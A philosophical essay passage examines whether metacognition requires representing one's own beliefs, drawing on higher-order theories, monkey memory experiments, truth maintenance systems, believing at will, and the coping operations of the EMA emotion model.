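None of the four explicitly requires the thought "I am in this state". The monitor in HOT-2 could produce a single number for how much to trust a signal. HOT-3 requires that this number affect what the agent believes.

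*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI* (2025) tests the idea on artificial agents. It measures type-2 AUROC, the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An agent with no insight into its own accuracy scores 0.5, and one with perfect insight scores 1. The experiment disables the agent's self-model to separate its performance from its ability to tell when it is right. An agent that performed well but could no longer tell when it was right would resemble a person with blindsight.

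This would be useful evidence about monitoring, but Rosenthal distinguishes monitoring a state from being aware of it. People sometimes give up on a problem and the answer comes to them later. Something must have checked the intermediate steps for relevance, yet they were never aware of those steps. One can also be aware of a thought without assessing it. By his standard, an agent could score 1 on the test and have no higher-order awareness.

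### Five tests for a higher-order representation

These disagreements yield five questions to ask about any supposed representation of an agent's own mind.

1. **Is it about a mental state?** "Morphine hastens death" is about a drug, so it fails however firmly someone believes it. Critics ask why thinking about a mental state should make it conscious when thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Lycan's reply is that a rock isn't a mental state, so it was never a candidate.
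2. **Does it represent the state as a mental state?** One can use "sees green" to mean only that something green is in front of an animal's eyes. An animal could grasp that without any idea of experience. Robert Van Gulick suggests that a creature's behaviour could represent its states implicitly, but drinking already implies thirst in this sense, so almost any creature would pass.
3. **Does the agent ascribe the state to itself?** "Jimmy's mother is afraid" is about a mental state, but someone else's.
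4. **Is it occurrent and asserted?** The agent must actually have the thought and take it to be true.
5. **Can it be wrong about the state?** If it can, there is something besides the state itself that could fail to match it.

The theories don't all demand the same answers.

| Theory | About a mental state? | As a mental state? | As one's own? | Occurrent and asserted? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
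| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the state may not exist |
| Inner sense (Armstrong, Lycan) | Yes | Yes, without concepts | Not explicitly | Occurrent, but more like a perception than a thought | Yes |
| Dispositional (Carruthers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a disposition is enough | No, according to Carruthers |
| Self-representational (Kriegel, Gennaro) | Yes, the same state or part of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The state must exist, but Kriegel's version allows a mismatch |
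| Emotional consciousness (LeDoux and Brown) | Yes, an earlier representation | Yes, though they describe it loosely as representing information again | Yes, for emotions | Yes | Yes about its causes, no about the emotion felt |
| Reality monitoring (Lau) | Yes, a perceptual signal | Only as reliable or unreliable | No | It is a current judgement | Yes |

The fifth question is better as a diagnostic than as a requirement, because Carruthers designed his theory to rule out error. He argued that a perception of green also represents "seems green" when a system that understands experience can use that perception. The second content depends on the first, so the two always match.

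All six theories require a "yes" to the first question. Lau's has the fewest further requirements, but it is a theory of perception. Applying it to a belief about morphine would require a mechanism that assessed whether the belief was reliable. A mechanism that registered only how unpleasant the expected outcome was would be assessing the outcome rather than the belief.

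## Can a system control its own beliefs without representing them as beliefs?

Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A student does both when she notices that she keeps forgetting a French verb and goes over it again. A system might control its beliefs without any concept of belief, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without any concept of heat. A common definition of metacognition, "thinking about thinking", would exclude this kind of control because it makes metacognition a form of metarepresentation.

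### Two levels

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) presents an influential scheme that divides mental processes into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta-level, which regulates it. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information about what is happening there, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping its processes. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The relation runs only one way, because the meta-level has a model of the object level but the object level has no model of the meta-level.

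The student first decides how well she needs to know each verb to pass her exam. After each attempt to learn one, she judges how well she knows it. She keeps studying it until her judgement reaches the standard she set, and then moves on. Her judgement can be badly wrong. In one experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, but they recalled only 49 percent.

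The student's model of her memory is a metarepresentation, since she judges that she knows the verb. But Nelson and Narens support their claim that a meta-level needs a model by citing a 1970 result in control theory. Conant and Ashby, who proved it, used "model" in a much weaker sense. Roughly, they showed that the simplest regulator that works as well as possible must have states that correspond to the states of whatever it regulates. A metal strip that bends as a room warms up has such states.

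A meta-level could therefore control the student's revision by keeping one number for each verb, raising it when she practises the verb and lowering it as time passes. The number would represent the state of her memory, and could misrepresent it. But it would not represent that state as a memory, so it would fail the second test drawn from higher-order theories.

### Monkeys that turn down a memory test

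Animals can't tell researchers how sure they are, so experimenters give them a way to act on it. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton published such an experiment with two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, and the test was to pick it out from a set of four after a delay. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. On two thirds of the trials, after the delay but before the four pictures appeared, the monkey could decline the test and get an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On the other third, it had to take the test.

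The forced tests show how well the monkey would do if it couldn't decline. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses, with a one in four chance of being right. It would get 62.5 percent of forced tests right (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25). If it declined tests at random, it would do equally well on the tests it chose to take. If it declined whenever it had forgotten, it would get all the tests it took right.

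Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the tests he forced on them. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, their memory worsened with longer delays and they declined tests after long delays, but they still did well on the long-delay tests they chose. Crystal (2019) reproduces the data for one monkey, whose advantage on chosen tests was largest when the test was hard.

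Something inside the monkeys must have guided their choice, most likely the strength of their memory. If they had learned to decline based only on the length of the wait, they would have done equally well on chosen and forced tests at any given delay. They also couldn't have been reacting to a hard-looking set of pictures, because they hadn't seen it yet.

Hampton (2019) favours a rich interpretation of results like these, arguing that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. On this reading, the monkey declines because it detects that it has forgotten.

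In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers gives a first-order explanation. Carruthers thinks researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. Executive processes, such as directing attention or searching memory, control other processes without representing them as mental. Metarepresentational processes represent one's own mental states as such. The monkey needs only the first kind, plus a rule like "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever its memory image shows. If it has no image, it declines. A person following the same rule might say, "I took the test when I could remember the picture," which describes her memory even though the rule is about what was on the screen.

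Carruthers's explanations also rely on beliefs and desires having different strengths. Say a peanut is worth 10 to the monkey and a pellet is worth 5. If the monkey's belief that the picture was a flower has a strength of 0.9, taking the test is worth about 9, so it takes the test. If the belief has a strength of only 0.4, the test is worth about 4 and the pellet is the better choice. The strength of the belief affects the decision, but the monkey doesn't need a belief about that strength.

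In other experiments, animals judge whether a pattern of dots is sparse or dense, and can opt out when it is hard to tell. Carruthers suggests that the animal imagines pressing the "dense" key, expects to fail, and feels bad about pressing it. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe this as a first-order estimate of risk. They also argue that an animal that looks for missing information is moved by something like curiosity about its surroundings. It asks, in effect, "Where is the food?" and doesn't need to ask whether it knows where the food is.

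The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) agrees that animals can do all this without representing their mental states as mental states, but she holds that they still monitor their own cognitive activity, an ability she calls procedural metacognition. In *How does metacognition work?*, she explains that an animal's evaluation of this activity takes the form of a feeling, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty. Feelings come in degrees and are pleasant or unpleasant, so they can encourage an animal to go ahead or make it hold back. On her theory, these feelings depend on how the underlying process is running, and only indirectly on what the memory is about, so they can mislead. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of hurried reasoning, in which an answer that comes easily seems correct even though the person has overlooked something.

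Carruthers thinks the monkey is evaluating an action and its chance of success, while Proust thinks it is evaluating its own remembering. It is hard to decide between these views using Hampton's experiment, because a weak memory both lowers the monkey's chance of getting the peanut and makes remembering harder.

The evidence that monkeys monitor something has grown since 2001. Kornell, Son and Terrace showed monkeys six pictures and then had them find one of the six among nine. After answering, the monkeys chose between a risky bet, which gave a large reward only if they were right, and a safe bet, which gave a small reward either way. They took the risky bet more often after correct answers than after mistakes. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science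 reports a growing consensus that many of the animal tests show procedural metacognition, meaning evaluation skills that come from past outcomes rather than from beliefs or theories about the mind.

Carruthers also proposes a test on people. He thinks many autistic people have difficulty with metarepresentation. If opting out doesn't require metarepresentation, those who do have difficulty with it should still opt out at the right times, but their reports of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. He knew of no such experiment when he wrote. Finding this pattern would support him and Proust equally, since neither thinks that opting out requires a concept of uncertainty.

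### A program that withdraws its own conclusions

Some programs manage their beliefs in quite sophisticated ways, and researchers can inspect a program's steps directly instead of having to infer them, as they do with a monkey. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records a program's reasons for each conclusion so that it can withdraw the conclusion when the reasons fail. The system marks each statement "in" if the program currently has a valid reason to accept it, and "out" if not.

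Here is a small example:

1. A clinical trial found that the drug is safe. (In, as a starting assumption.)
2. Someone falsified the trial's data. (Out, because the program has no reason to accept it.)
3. The drug is safe. (In, because line 1 is in and line 2 is out.)

Suppose an investigator's report gives the program a reason to accept line 2, so the system marks that line "in". The reason for line 3 required line 2 to be out, so that reason fails and the system marks line 3 "out". If the program had concluded from line 3 that a hospital should order more of the drug, it would withdraw that conclusion too. It wouldn't conclude that the drug is dangerous, because "out" means only that it has no working reason to accept a statement. That claim would need its own line and reasons.

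This fits Nelson and Narens's scheme well because the marks and recorded reasons serve as a model of the program's conclusions, and the system uses them to decide which to keep.

The marks do carry some information about the program's beliefs. The "in" beside line 3 describes the status of line 3 rather than the drug, since the drug could be safe while line 3 is out. The program accepts that the drug is safe partly because it doesn't accept that anyone falsified the data, so its reason for line 3 depends on the absence of a belief.

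People reason like this too. In the 1980s the logician Robert Moore gave the example of a man who is sure he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. Moore's logic for such reasoning has a symbol that roughly means "I believe that", so one could write the reason for line 3 as "the trial found that the drug is safe, and I do not believe that anyone falsified the data". In these three lines, Doyle's system checks a mark and acts on the result, without using such a symbol. Both systems could withdraw the same conclusion at the same moment, although only Moore's contains a formula about its beliefs.

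To represent line 3 as a belief, a system would have to treat it as something that could be marked "in" and still be false. When Doyle's system finds a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the assumptions behind them and rejects one of those assumptions. Each step uses only the lines, the marks and the recorded reasons, even though the process looks like discovering a mistake. In this example, the program can't conclude that it was wrong about the drug yesterday, or that a doctor who hasn't seen the report probably still thinks the drug is safe.

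The system would run the same way if its lines stood for gates on a canal and "in" meant "open". But the symbols of any program can be reinterpreted like this, including those of a program that uses Moore's symbol for belief, so this doesn't settle what the lines represent. What the program can do with its symbols is better evidence.

### Why people can't believe at will

Doyle's system drops a belief because the reasons for it have failed. A person may want to drop a belief because it is frightening, and philosophers have asked whether anyone could do this simply by deciding to. In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that nobody could, because of the nature of belief and not just a limit of human psychology.

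Williams's argument starts from the idea that to believe something is to take it to be true. If I could form beliefs just by choosing to, I could form one without regard to its truth. But if I knew I had formed it that way, I couldn't go on regarding it as a belief about how things are. So I could never know that I had acquired any particular belief at will. He thought that if I had this ability, I would have to be able to know that I had it, and he couldn't see how I could.

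Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary community, the Credamites. Now and then a Credamite thinks it would be good to believe something, wills himself to believe it, and immediately forgets having done so. He knows that he sometimes does this, but he can never identify a current belief that he acquired this way. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, similarly notes that people know they forget things but can't name anything they still don't remember.

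In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) agrees with Williams that we can't believe at will, but explains it differently. She distinguishes two ways of controlling a belief. In evaluative control, you change a belief by answering the question of whether it is true. Suppose you think it takes 45 minutes to drive to the airport, and then learn you have to leave at rush hour. In reconsidering how long the drive will take, you already change your belief. In managerial control, you act on a belief as you might act on a coffee cup. If you can't sleep because you are worried about friends driving home through a storm, you might phone them to stop worrying. If they answer, you will believe that they are safe.

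The two kinds of control respond to different reasons. If your friends picked up the phone, that is a reason to think they are safe, whereas the prospect of sleeping better if you thought so is only a reason to want that belief. However convincing you find the second reason, it can give you only some other attitude, such as a wish to believe that they are safe or a plan to bring the belief about. On Hieronymi's view, then, the Credamites quickly make themselves believe things, but they don't believe at will. *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) compares them to someone who could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup, which would be easier than chopping vegetables but no more voluntary.

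She thinks the same is true of intentions. A government might want to intend to retaliate against an attack, because the intention would deter attackers, and yet see no good reason to retaliate if attacked. It can't form the intention just because having it would be useful. But it could rig its bombs to explode on its own soil unless it launched them, which would give it a reason to retaliate.

Only managerial control seems to require a thought about the attitude itself. The question "Are my friends safe?" is about your friends, while "Would it be good to believe that my friends are safe?" is also about one of your beliefs. The intention that leads you to pick up the phone is also about that belief.

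The division is less clear for beliefs that make themselves true. Suppose a nervous singer will sing well if and only if she believes she will. To work out whether she will sing well, she may have to consider what she believes, so even evaluative control would involve a metarepresentation. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) uses self-fulfilling beliefs like hers to challenge Williams. Hieronymi's account can accommodate them because she allows that a reason for wanting a belief can sometimes also bear on whether it is true.

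Several philosophers have since developed the idea that revising a belief for reasons is a real form of control. *Attitudinal Control* argues that this control is more fundamental than our voluntary control over our actions, since we form and revise our intentions in the same way. In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl holds that conditional beliefs start and guide mental behaviour, as plans do for action. A conditional belief can be entirely about the world, as in "if the road is flooded, the drive will take two hours", so this kind of control needn't involve any thought about one's own mind.

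### Could an automatic process manage a belief?

Suppose we give each line in the program that uses Doyle's system a number for how bad things would be if the line were true. We also add a routine that deletes the reasons for any line that is marked "in" and has a number above some limit. If the program had concluded that the drug was harmful, and that line's number was above the limit, the routine would delete the reason and the system would mark the line "out". The program would have dropped the conclusion because of how bad things would be if it were true, even though the evidence hadn't changed. To do this, the routine needs only the mark, the number and a way to delete reasons.

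Hieronymi wouldn't call this managerial control, because that requires an intention. She says that if a strong desire merely causes someone to believe something, the person hasn't exercised any control. Her distinction is about what a person does, and it leaves open what a process inside the person might do. Nelson and Narens use "control" for any case in which the meta-level changes the object level, which includes the routine. In their sense, a system can control its beliefs without representing them as beliefs. On Hieronymi's account, though, the agent isn't controlling its beliefs when this happens.

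The routine deletes the reasons only for statements that the program accepts, but it doesn't have to represent those statements as beliefs to do this. A coin-sorting machine can separate pounds from pennies by weight without representing either as money. Similarly, the routine picks out accepted statements by their marks, and it would do so whether or not the program represented the fact that an accepted statement can be false.

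Williams would have doubted that a program like this has beliefs to control. He imagined a machine that gathers information about the world and reports it, but has no will and so can't choose to lie. He would credit it with something like knowledge, but not with anything like belief. He required less of animals, which he thought could have beliefs in an impoverished sense. If we apply that weaker standard to programs too, whether a state counts as a belief depends on how it responds to evidence and guides action, and the accepted lines may qualify.

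In any case, his argument against believing at will doesn't apply to the routine, because it concerns someone who knows they chose a belief regardless of its truth and must still regard it as true. The program keeps no record of why the reason disappeared, so unlike a Credamite, it doesn't have to forget anything.

But the routine is much less flexible than a person. Someone who wants to stop worrying about her friends can phone them, take a sleeping pill or ask her husband to reassure her. She can also foresee that his reassurance won't help if she knows he is only being kind, which requires understanding that her belief depends on what she takes to be evidence. The routine can only delete a reason. If the same report arrives the next day, the program will accept the unwelcome conclusion again until the routine deletes the reason again.

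## Are EMA's coping operations about the agent's own mental states?

EMA could represent a character's own mental states. Marsella and Gratch describe emotion-focused strategies as influencing an agent's "epistemic or motivational states", and EMA's record attaches agents' names to preferences and intentions. A simpler program could bring the same relief while storing much less. It could delete the reasons for a frightening conclusion without representing that conclusion as a belief.

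Gratch and Marsella don't ask this question in their descriptions of the model, though several of their remarks bear on it. Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, comes closer by arguing that emotions in general represent a person's own beliefs and desires, but that argument is about how emotions arise, not coping. Any answer about coping has to come from applying general theories to EMA's published design, and the designers might disagree with it.

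### The case that EMA represents its own mind

Gratch and Marsella describe the marks for intentions in the 2004 version as attributing those intentions to agents. Preferences are also attributed to particular agents. A file that separates what Dr. Tom wants from what Jimmy wants seems to be about both their minds, including Dr. Tom's own.

Coping uses these entries in a way that resembles self-knowledge, since it traces an emotion to its source and ranks the changes that would relieve it. A person who did this knowingly might think, "I'm afraid because I believe the morphine will kill him sooner, and I'd be less afraid if I were less sure." The program finds and uses the same link between belief and fear.

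EMA also deals with conflicts between commitments. The standard approach in AI is to abandon a commitment that is inconsistent with the agent's beliefs. Gratch and Marsella point out that people can stay strongly committed to a belief that contradicts what they see. In their proposal, appraisal identifies the most serious conflicts, such as the one between Dr. Tom's intention to give morphine and his intention to preserve life. Coping then drops one of the intentions or changes a belief to resolve the conflict.

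They draw a broader conclusion from this, that coping includes "meta-level control of problem solving and belief revision" and moves problem solving to a "meta-space" when something threatens Dr. Tom's goals. Ordinary problem solving takes a goal as given and looks for actions that would achieve it. In the meta-space, Dr. Tom can drop the goal, care less about it, or change his beliefs about what threatens it. If those are the options, it is natural to say that the program is considering his goals and beliefs.

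In the 2002 version, when coping changes a belief, Marsella and Gratch mark it as "derived" to distinguish it from beliefs that perception has changed. If the sergeant blames the mother, his record contains the belief that she caused the collision and also a mark on that belief. The mark concerns where the belief came from rather than the collision, so it is the clearest example in any version of EMA of stored information about a belief.

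### What the entries are about

When Dr. Tom goes into denial, the program changes the probability of "Death Hastened", a proposition about Jimmy. For the change to be about Dr. Tom's belief, his record would need a different proposition, such as "Dr. Tom believes that the morphine will hasten Jimmy's death", which could have its own probability. No such proposition appears in the published diagrams of his record.

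Reisenzein's model of belief helps explain why the number doesn't fill this gap. In the model, memory holds sentences in an internal language, each tagged with how strongly the person believes it and how much they want it to be true. Suppose Mary gives her candidate a 5 percent chance of winning an election and moderately wants them to win. Her memory holds the sentence "the candidate wins" with a belief tag of 0.05 and a desire tag of 50. The 0.05 makes the rest of her mind treat the sentence as improbable, and she doesn't need a second sentence about how confident she is. EMA's 90 percent works in much the same way, because it makes the planner and the appraisal rules treat Jimmy's earlier death as likely. Lowering it to 80 makes Dr. Tom less sure without giving him a belief about how sure he is.

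Gratch and Marsella first call the causal interpretation an explicit representation of the agent's current mental state, but later in the same section they write that it "defines" that state. If it defines Dr. Tom's mental state, it is his set of beliefs and intentions, and it represents morphine, Jimmy and the mother. Only the first wording implies that he represents his own mind. The second fits the program better, because EMA has no other store of beliefs for the causal interpretation to describe.

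Tracing fear back to its source doesn't require a description of a belief either. Many spreadsheets can take the total a user wants, work out what one of the inputs would have to be, and change it, without representing that input as a belief. Coping likewise follows the formula for fear back to the two numbers in it. EMA detects the clash between Dr. Tom's intentions because giving morphine would undo a state he intends to maintain, which is a clash between outcomes. A traveller can similarly notice, without thinking about her own intentions, that lunch in Bristol and a two o'clock meeting in Leeds won't both fit into one day.

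Coping also ranks the program's own operations, which is harder to dismiss as evidence that EMA represents its own mental states. In Soar, coping stores preferences among operators such as "update belief" and "update intention", and these preferences do refer to things the character's mind might do. But a printer's queue also refers to jobs the printer might do, and the printer can do them without representing what a document is. The test is whether the program can use a belief in a way that depends on its being a belief, such as by treating it as possibly wrong.

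An unexpected event would be an obvious reason for an agent to suspect that its own knowledge is faulty. Gratch and Marsella concede that their 2004 model detects unexpected events but doesn't attribute them to a defect in its knowledge, so these events can't prompt it to learn. A character startled by a noise may find out what made it, but doesn't conclude that its understanding of the situation was faulty.

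The derived mark is a slightly stronger candidate. In the 2002 program, coping can't overwrite a belief that came from perception or from teammates, so a belief's origin affects what may happen to it. Marsella and Gratch also suggest that beliefs changed by coping should perhaps be less permanent, though they describe no rule that makes them so. A library might stamp some books "donated" and sell those first when it runs out of shelves. The stamp is about the book, not the book's subject, and a clerk can follow the rule without knowing that books make claims. The derived mark is about a belief in the same sense, and the program could even attach it to the wrong belief. But the mark isn't connected to the possibility that the mother is innocent, as the thought "I only believe this because it suits me" would be if the sergeant could have it.

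### What EMA can't appraise

People have feelings about their own mental states, such as shame at envious thoughts or annoyance at their own indecision. If EMA represented a character's mind, we might expect it to produce feelings like these, but in the 2004 version only physical actions count as events, so a character can't regret a decision. Gratch and Marsella note that the same limit applies to communication. A character can be upset by what a message implies, but it can't blame whoever delivered the message.

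Marsella and Gratch wrote in 2009 that the events people appraise "may be physical or mental", which seems to lift this limit, but the remark is part of a list of what appraisal theories require of a model and comes before they describe EMA itself. The program they describe appraises every relevant proposition in the record. This removes one obstacle, since a proposition about a mental state could get an appraisal frame like any other, but somebody would have to add that proposition to the record. The pigeon simulation has eight propositions, such as whether there is a sound, whether the umbrella is up and whether the bird is hurt.

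In that simulation, attending to the noise comes close to being a mental action. The designers labelled it as an action that senses the sound, so that coping can select it when the actor needs information. But they gave it no effects in the record, and a script makes her see the bird about 200 milliseconds later. EMA appraises propositions, and attending doesn't change any of them in her plans, so she can't regret having looked, even if what she sees frightens her.

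EMA's characters also don't estimate how well they could adjust to bad news. The 2004 article lists adaptability, meaning whether a person can live with the consequences of an event, among the appraisal variables in psychologists' theories. The 2009 article mentions a similar idea, internal power, which covers a person's ability to give up a cherished goal or overturn a preconception. EMA calculates neither, although Gratch and Marsella thought in 2004 that adaptability would be straightforward to add.

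This is a real gap in a model of emotion-focused coping. Imagine two doctors with equally little control over whether Jimmy dies sooner, one of whom knows from past cases that she never manages to stop caring. She has a reason not to bother trying. EMA would steer both doctors towards the same strategies, because it turns to emotion-focused coping when the outcome is out of reach, without judging whether the character's own attitudes are within reach. (The program does check that a number can still move within the range the user has set. That is a limit on the number, and the character has no opinion about it.)

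### Labels on the agent's own intentions

The hardest entry to classify is the label that marks an action as intended by the agent itself. It helps to start with entries about other people, which Gratch and Marsella call "second-order representations of desire". In their example, Dr. Tom does not want to provide morphine but believes that Jimmy wants it. EMA stores the two preferences in the same format, but the example describes Jimmy's preference as something Dr. Tom has a belief about and Dr. Tom's own preference as just what he wants.

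The entry for Jimmy is a metarepresentation, though a limited one. It can be wrong, since Jimmy may mind an earlier death far more than the −20 in Dr. Tom's record suggests. It is limited partly because the program saves computing time by giving other agents preferences only about things they value for their own sake, as Gratch and Marsella explain in their technical report. Dr. Tom can represent Jimmy as wanting the pain to end, but not as wanting his mother's approval as a means of ending it.

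We can tell which of these a label on an intention resembles by looking at how the program creates and uses the label. Once the program marks the end of Jimmy's pain as something Dr. Tom intends, the planner starts searching for a way to achieve it. The program then marks each step of the resulting plan as intended too, including the mother's approval.

Suppose that a programming error adds the label to an action nobody chose, such as moving Jimmy to another ward. The planner would start arranging the move, so Dr. Tom would have acquired a new intention, not a false belief about his intentions. If the same error changed Jimmy's −20 to +20, Dr. Tom would be wrong about Jimmy, whose wishes would not have changed. The label directs the planner, so if the planner did something else, the mistake would be in what it did and not in the label. This is a reason to call the label an intention and not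 a description of one.

EMA also predicts an action's effects using the probability that an agent intends the action, and this probability looks more like a description of a mental state. For somebody else's action, it is plainly an estimate of what is in their mind. In the 2009 diagram of the pigeon simulation, the actor's own action also has such a probability, separate from the label for her intention.

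Marsella and Gratch describe no case in which that probability doesn't match the label. If the program could set the probability independently, it could be wrong about the label, and EMA would have something like the doubt of a person who says, "I've told everyone I'm quitting, but I'm not sure I really mean to." But relying on one's own intention doesn't require thinking about it. Someone who puts the potatoes on at six because dinner is at seven is relying on her intention to cook the rest, but she may be thinking only about dinner.

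The label would be most like a description once the action was over. In the pigeon simulation, the program moves an action from the future plans to the causal history as soon as the action begins. If the label moves with it, then after the actor has raised the umbrella, the label can no longer lead her to raise it and can only record that she meant to. Marsella and Gratch allow blame to depend on what an agent intended and foresaw. A program that judged its own character's guilt in this way would be using a record of the character's past mental states. But their examples concern other people's intentions, and none of the coping strategies changes the record of what a character once meant to do.

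The label also identifies whose intention it is, but only by name. The actor's intention to strike is labelled "sgt", short for the sergeant she was playing, just as anyone else's would be labelled with their name. A man with amnesia can read that Thomas Reed has resigned without realising that he is Thomas Reed. EMA avoids this confusion because its appraisal rules distinguish the character's own perspective from other people's, so the program treats the right entries as the character's own. Whether that amounts to a thought with "I" in it depends on how much such a thought requires. A philosopher who thinks that "I" is only a matter of which states guide one's own actions could accept that it does.

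### The sergeant's distress

A sample appraisal frame in the 2002 paper looks even more like a higher-order thought. Among other things, it contains these entries:

- Emotion type: distress
- Intensity: 59.3
- Self: sergeant
- Object: the child's critical injuries
- Cause: the collision

As a sentence, the frame would read, "The sergeant is distressed about the child's critical injuries, which the collision caused." It has an emotion and an owner, and the program holds it as current. But EMA has no separate distress for the frame to describe. If an error raised the intensity to 80, the sergeant would be more distressed and act accordingly, rather than be mistaken about how distressed he was.

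The structure that the program builds to choose a coping strategy is a better candidate for a representation of the agent's own mental states. It includes the sergeant's distress of 59.3 and, separately, the distress of 40.3 that he believes the lieutenant feels. The lieutenant's figure can certainly be wrong, since a human trainee plays that part and may feel no such distress. The sergeant's figure could be wrong too, because it is stored outside the frame it refers to. If his distress changed before the program updated the structure, the program would choose a strategy for an emotion he no longer had.

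So EMA may well have a minimal representation of the character's own emotion, but it uses this for little more than helping to determine whether the emotion is strong enough to call for coping. That gives little reason to think that the program represents distress as a feeling and not just as a number that is too high. More importantly for coping, the sergeant then changes a belief about the mother, and nothing in the structure represents that belief as a belief.

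### Emotions as information about the mind

On Reisenzein's theory, the distress itself would already be about the sergeant's mind. The theory holds that the mind automatically compares each new belief with its existing beliefs and desires. When Mary learns that her candidate has won, one mechanism detects that the news conflicts with what she expected, and another detects that it matches what she wanted. If the belief tag is 0.05, the desire tag is 50, and Mary has no doubt about the news, the mechanisms produce an unexpectedness signal of 0.95 and a desiredness signal of 50. Signals above a certain strength cause conscious feelings, here surprise and pleasure.

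Reisenzein compares these mechanisms to sense organs that respond to the state of a person's beliefs and desires instead of to the outside world. Their signals don't use concepts, so Mary can feel surprised without thinking, "One of my beliefs was false." In a manuscript with the same title, *Emotions as Metarepresentational States of Mind*, Reisenzein defines metarepresentations as representations of one's own mental states and processes. The signals count as metarepresentations under this definition because it doesn't require a concept of belief.

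This is the best published support for answering "yes". Reisenzein cites EMA as a related model and uses its formula as an example of how to calculate an emotion's strength from a belief and a desire. Dr. Tom's fear therefore carries some information about what he believes and wants.

However, EMA lacks the comparisons that the argument mainly relies on. Its surprise depends on whether an event has a known cause, not on whether the event contradicts an earlier belief. Its joy doesn't depend on a change either. Reisenzein points out that people value their health highly without usually feeling joyful about it, because their desire for it was fulfilled long ago. Under EMA's rules, a character who values its health and is certain of having it gets a joy frame for as long as both remain true. The frame is a continuing assessment of a fact, whereas Mary's pleasure signals that one of her desires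 has just been met.

A state can also carry information about something without being about it. A car's fuel gauge varies with both the fuel in the tank and the current in its wire, but it represents the fuel. Similarly, Dr. Tom's fear varies with his stored numbers, but the frame identifies Jimmy's death as the object of the fear, and the planner can respond by looking for ways to prevent the death. EMA builds the event into the frame, whereas Reisenzein holds that emotions only appear to be directed at events, which leaves more room for them to be about the mind.

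Even if Reisenzein is right about fear, denial need not be metarepresentational. Dr. Tom's fear would represent something about his beliefs and desires, but his denial would be a response to that fear. Similarly, aspirin doesn't represent anything, even if the headache it treats represents something about the state of the body.

### Four strategies and five tests

The higher-order theories suggested five questions about a supposed representation of one's own mind. The table applies them to whatever each strategy changes in the record. The answers are inferences from the published design, since Gratch and Marsella don't ask these questions.

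| | Denial | Shifting blame | Resignation | Suppressing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the program changes | The probability that morphine will hasten death | Who is responsible for an event | An intention, which it deletes | It adds an intention not to monitor something |
| Is it about a mental state? | No, it is about a drug | Usually not, but it may involve another person's intentions | No, the intention was about an outcome | Arguably, it is about the agent's own looking |
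| Does it represent the state as a mental state? | No | Not the agent's own | No | There is no sign of it |
| Does the agent ascribe the state to itself? | No | No | No, though the intention was its own | Only in that the setting controls this agent |
| Is it occurrent and asserted? | Yes, but as a claim about morphine | Yes, but as a claim about the event | No, a deletion asserts nothing | It is in force, but it is not a claim |
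| Can it be wrong about the state? | No, only about morphine | No, only about the event or the other person | No | No, an intention isn't true or false |

Denial is the clearest example of a coping operation that is not about the agent's own mental states. Resignation does alter one of the character's attitudes, so it may seem less clear, but altering an attitude is different from representing it. Dr. Tom can stop trying to protect Jimmy's life without thinking "I give up", just as people can lose interest in a hobby without noticing.

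Blame can involve a thought about someone else's mind. If the 2009 program blamed the mother partly because she meant to block the road, it would rely on a claim about her intention. Wishful thinking could also involve a claim about intention. Marsella and Gratch give the example of a 50 percent chance that the bird will attack, which reflects uncertainty about what it intends. An actor who coped by lowering that figure would in effect be deciding that the bird meant no harm. Neither change would count as a higher-order state, because neither would be about the character's own mind.

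Of EMA's coping operations, suppressing information comes closest to being about the agent's own mental states, because the program forms an intention about monitoring, which the character's own perceptual system does. A person who leaves a test result unopened usually knows that if she reads it, she will believe it and be unable to stop worrying. In EMA, monitoring consists of turning towards something and observing whether a proposition is true, or in some cases just waiting 50 milliseconds for an event to occur. The program can do this without representing what the character would come to believe if it looked.

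### Where the answer depends on the theory

On Rosenthal's theory, none of the four strategies produces a higher-order thought, because none leaves the character with an asserted thought that it is in some mental state. Under theories with weaker requirements, EMA more plausibly represents its own mental states, though mainly its emotions and intentions.

Inner-sense theorists don't think that representing one's own mental states requires concepts. They might accept Reisenzein's comparison between emotions and sense organs, and could then count an appraisal frame as a crude perception of the character's beliefs and desires. The frame would also be "higher-order" in LeDoux and Brown's looser sense, but their full theory requires memories of oneself and knowledge about fear, which EMA's characters lack.

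EMA fits poorly even with Lau's less demanding theory of reality monitoring. The 2009 version assumes that a character can observe the present state of the world with certainty, so it has no unreliable perceptions to sort from reliable ones. When coping lowers a probability, it does so because the outcome is unpleasant and hard to control, regardless of the quality of the evidence. The derived mark would come closer to what Lau describes, but only if the program treated beliefs with that mark as less trustworthy.

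Self-representational theories make the most difference because they hold that a conscious state represents itself, which challenges the choice between a label that describes an intention and a label that is one. A defender of EMA could argue that the actor's label leads her to strike and also, through the rule for predicting effects, represents her as intending to. This argument has some force if a symbol can get its content just from the program using it to predict what the actor will do. But if the program must also be able to treat an intention as something a person can misjudge, conceal or fail to act on, the label isn't enough, at least for the character's own intentions. Even if the argument succeeds, it would make the intention self-representing but not resignation, which only removes the intention.

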